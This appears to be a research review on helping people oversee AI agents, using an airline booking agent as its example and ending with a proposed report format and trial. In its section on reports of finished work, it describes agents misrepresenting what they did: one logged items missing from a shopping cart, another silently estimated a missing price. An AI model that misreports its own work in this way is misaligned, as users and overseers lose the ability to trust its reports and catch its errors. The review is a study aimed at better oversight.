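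On visual puzzles, 100 people in five groups got 24.6% right without help and between 53.5% and 60.5% with the AI's answer. Those who saw all the AI's probabilities did best, and replaced 37.5% of its wrong answers with the right one, compared with 16.2% for those who read a written explanation. But with only 20 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. On logic questions from a law-school entrance test, the order reversed. People who read the AI's explanation scored 72.5%, and those who saw the probabilities scored 47.0%, less than they would have scored by following the AI every time. A good explanation can expose a faulty argument because, unlike a list of probabilities, it gives the reader something to reason about.

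The same puzzle data include the best evidence on handing decisions over to a person. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the score would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% if the AI had decided alone whenever its first choice was well ahead of its second, and left the other decisions to the person. They worked this out afterwards from the same people's answers, so a new trial might show a smaller gain. Under this rule, the agent at the airline desk would change dates by itself and pass the insurance question to an employee.

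A clarifying question can remove the doubt, but models rarely ask one. In the puzzle, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5.5 on 6.2% and GPT-5 on 16.7%. When GPT-5 saw the pieces as pictures, it asked about twice as often on turns the original AI had got wrong (22.3%) as on turns the original AI had got right (11.1%). Newer models may ask more. These figures don't measure whether people's answers led to better results.

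### Reports of finished work

*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) lists agents misrepresenting their own actions among the failures that users complain about. It also found that people who had not experienced a given failure thought it would be harder to notice than people who had experienced it did.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied how well people catch such errors. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company, using an agent that operates a web browser. In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 finished attempts were wrong. In six, the agent couldn't find the child's price and estimated it, and only three people noticed. In another task, the agent's log recorded three items in a shopping cart that contained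 two, and the participant believed the log.

The researchers then built a report that lists the task's requirements, with a tick, a question mark or a cross beside each, and the assumptions the agent made. Every item links to the relevant screenshot. The third study compared it with the agent's ordinary log:

| | Ordinary log | Requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on the agent's answer | 72.9% | 77.1% |
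| Time taken when people caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when people accepted a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy was too small to mean much with 12 people (Hedges' g, the difference measured in standard deviations, was 0.18). The rise in misplaced confidence was large (0.85), although its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The green ticks probably contributed, because the report showed one for every requirement the agent reported as met, even when the agent was wrong.

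Links to evidence look more promising but are no better established. *HANSEL* (2026) gives people interactive evidence for a web agent's answer. With it, they submitted the right answer in 67.9% of trials where the agent was wrong, up from 60.7%, and in 96.4% of trials where it was right, up from 89.3%. All four percentages are consistent with 28 trials each, so each improvement may be as small as two answers.

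A report that every check passed can be especially misleading. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) had 36 people who knew some Python complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Although the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions, participants fixed the defect in only 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the final program at 4 or 5 out of 5.

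Visible failures made people more careful, but not for long. People fixed a hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when the checks had failed on the task just before, and in 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The numbers are small, though the difference remained after adjusting for task difficulty. A general reminder at the start of the day that "AI can make mistakes" would presumably wear off at least as fast, so a warning should appear with the result it concerns.

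### Requests for approval

A report that arrives before the agent acts gives the user a chance to prevent the error, but people who get too many requests stop reading them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and users' files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, an agent might ask permission to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

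A request should therefore describe the effect of an action rather than the command. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that practitioners also care whether the action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. The airline's policy already covers part of this, because the agent must list the details of a change before the customer says "yes". Saving such requests for actions that are hard to reverse would help, because an agent that also asks permission to search for flights teaches the customer to click "yes" automatically.

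### Success on similar past requests

An agent's own estimate of how likely it is to be right is often too high. An airline could instead tell customers how many earlier requests of the same kind the agent handled correctly, such as "46 of the last 50 changes like this were right." Customers can understand this figure, and the airline can verify it. The airline could also report pass^k, the chance of k successes in a row, which is more useful to an employee deciding which requests to leave to the agent than to a customer with one booking.

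A count of 46 successes in 50 date changes is also imprecise, since the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 81% to 98%, and an update to the model can make the record out of date. The count gives every date change the same figure, so it can't show which four went wrong. Customers can still use it to see that date changes are safer to leave to the agent than insurance questions.

The following evidence on past performance comes from decision aids. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested a tool that forecasts how many nurses a ward will need. Only 16 people took part, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants. They saw the forecasts alone and with shaded bands for uncertainty, in either order, and then with both the bands and a comparison of last month's forecasts with what had happened.

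People could identify the days that needed more or fewer staff almost perfectly, but they were bad at identifying the days with the most or least certain forecasts, with average scores between 0.28 and 0.50 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The bands lowered people's confidence in their decisions from 5.00 to 3.94 out of 7 without significantly changing their performance. Adding the past record brought confidence to 4.44, which was not significantly different from either earlier level. Everyone saw the record last, so practice may explain part of the increase.

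In a preliminary experiment, Cohen and colleagues told 27 people that the AI was right about 76% of the time. The participants' accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the AI's answers, so they evidently rejected many correct ones. The experiment had no group that wasn't told the 76%, so we can't tell whether the figure helped. People may learn more from watching the agent than from being told how accurate it is. Poelitz and colleagues cite an experiment by Rechkemmer and Yin in which observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did. In the study of hidden defects, people fixed 28% in the first round and 51% in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs turned out, though they had also had more practice by then.

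### What a useful report would contain

These findings suggest a short report that the customer reads before the agent cancels anything:

| Part | Example | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly what will happen | "I would cancel your Thursday flight and book the 2:10 p.m. on Friday, which lands in Boston at 5:40 p.m. You would pay $85 more." | Fewer wrong moves accepted in the puzzle study |
| Sources outside the agent | Links to the new flight and to the page of her policy on covered reasons | Small gains with a web agent |
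| Assumptions and gaps | "I assumed that your father's illness is a covered reason. The policy doesn't mention parents." | Errors found faster, accuracy about the same, more confidence in wrong answers |
| What the checks left out | "The booking system confirmed the seat and the price. Nobody has confirmed the insurance." | The hidden defects show the need, but the study didn't test such a line |
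| What she can undo | "You can cancel the new flight for 24 hours, but you may not get your old seat back." | Practitioners want it; no measured effect |
| Record on similar requests | "46 of the last 50 changes like this were right." | Decision aids only, with no clear effect |

The table deliberately omits the agent's own confidence percentage. An airline should add it only after labelled results show that it is lower for wrong bookings than for right ones, because the puzzle study suggests that a poorly targeted warning is worse than no warning. The agent should ask the customer when it is unsure about something she knows, and pass the request to an employee when it is unsure how to read the policy.

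A trial could test each part of the report separately. Employees would review proposed bookings in a copy of the airline's system, and software would randomly choose which parts each employee's reports include. The researchers would then use every employee's decisions to estimate the effect of each part. About one booking in ten should be wrong, since people who see errors constantly will be more alert than they would be at work. The researchers would record how many right and wrong bookings each employee accepts, what the employee checks and how long it takes.

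The trial needs about 770 decisions on wrong bookings to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in how often employees accept them. If each employee reviews 60 bookings, six of them wrong, that would take about 130 employees if every decision were independent. One person's decisions tend to be alike, so the trial needs more. A second trial should give the same reports to customers, who know their own plans better than any employee does but know much less about fares. Both trials should last several weeks, long enough to see whether people still read the reports after fifty correct bookings in a row.
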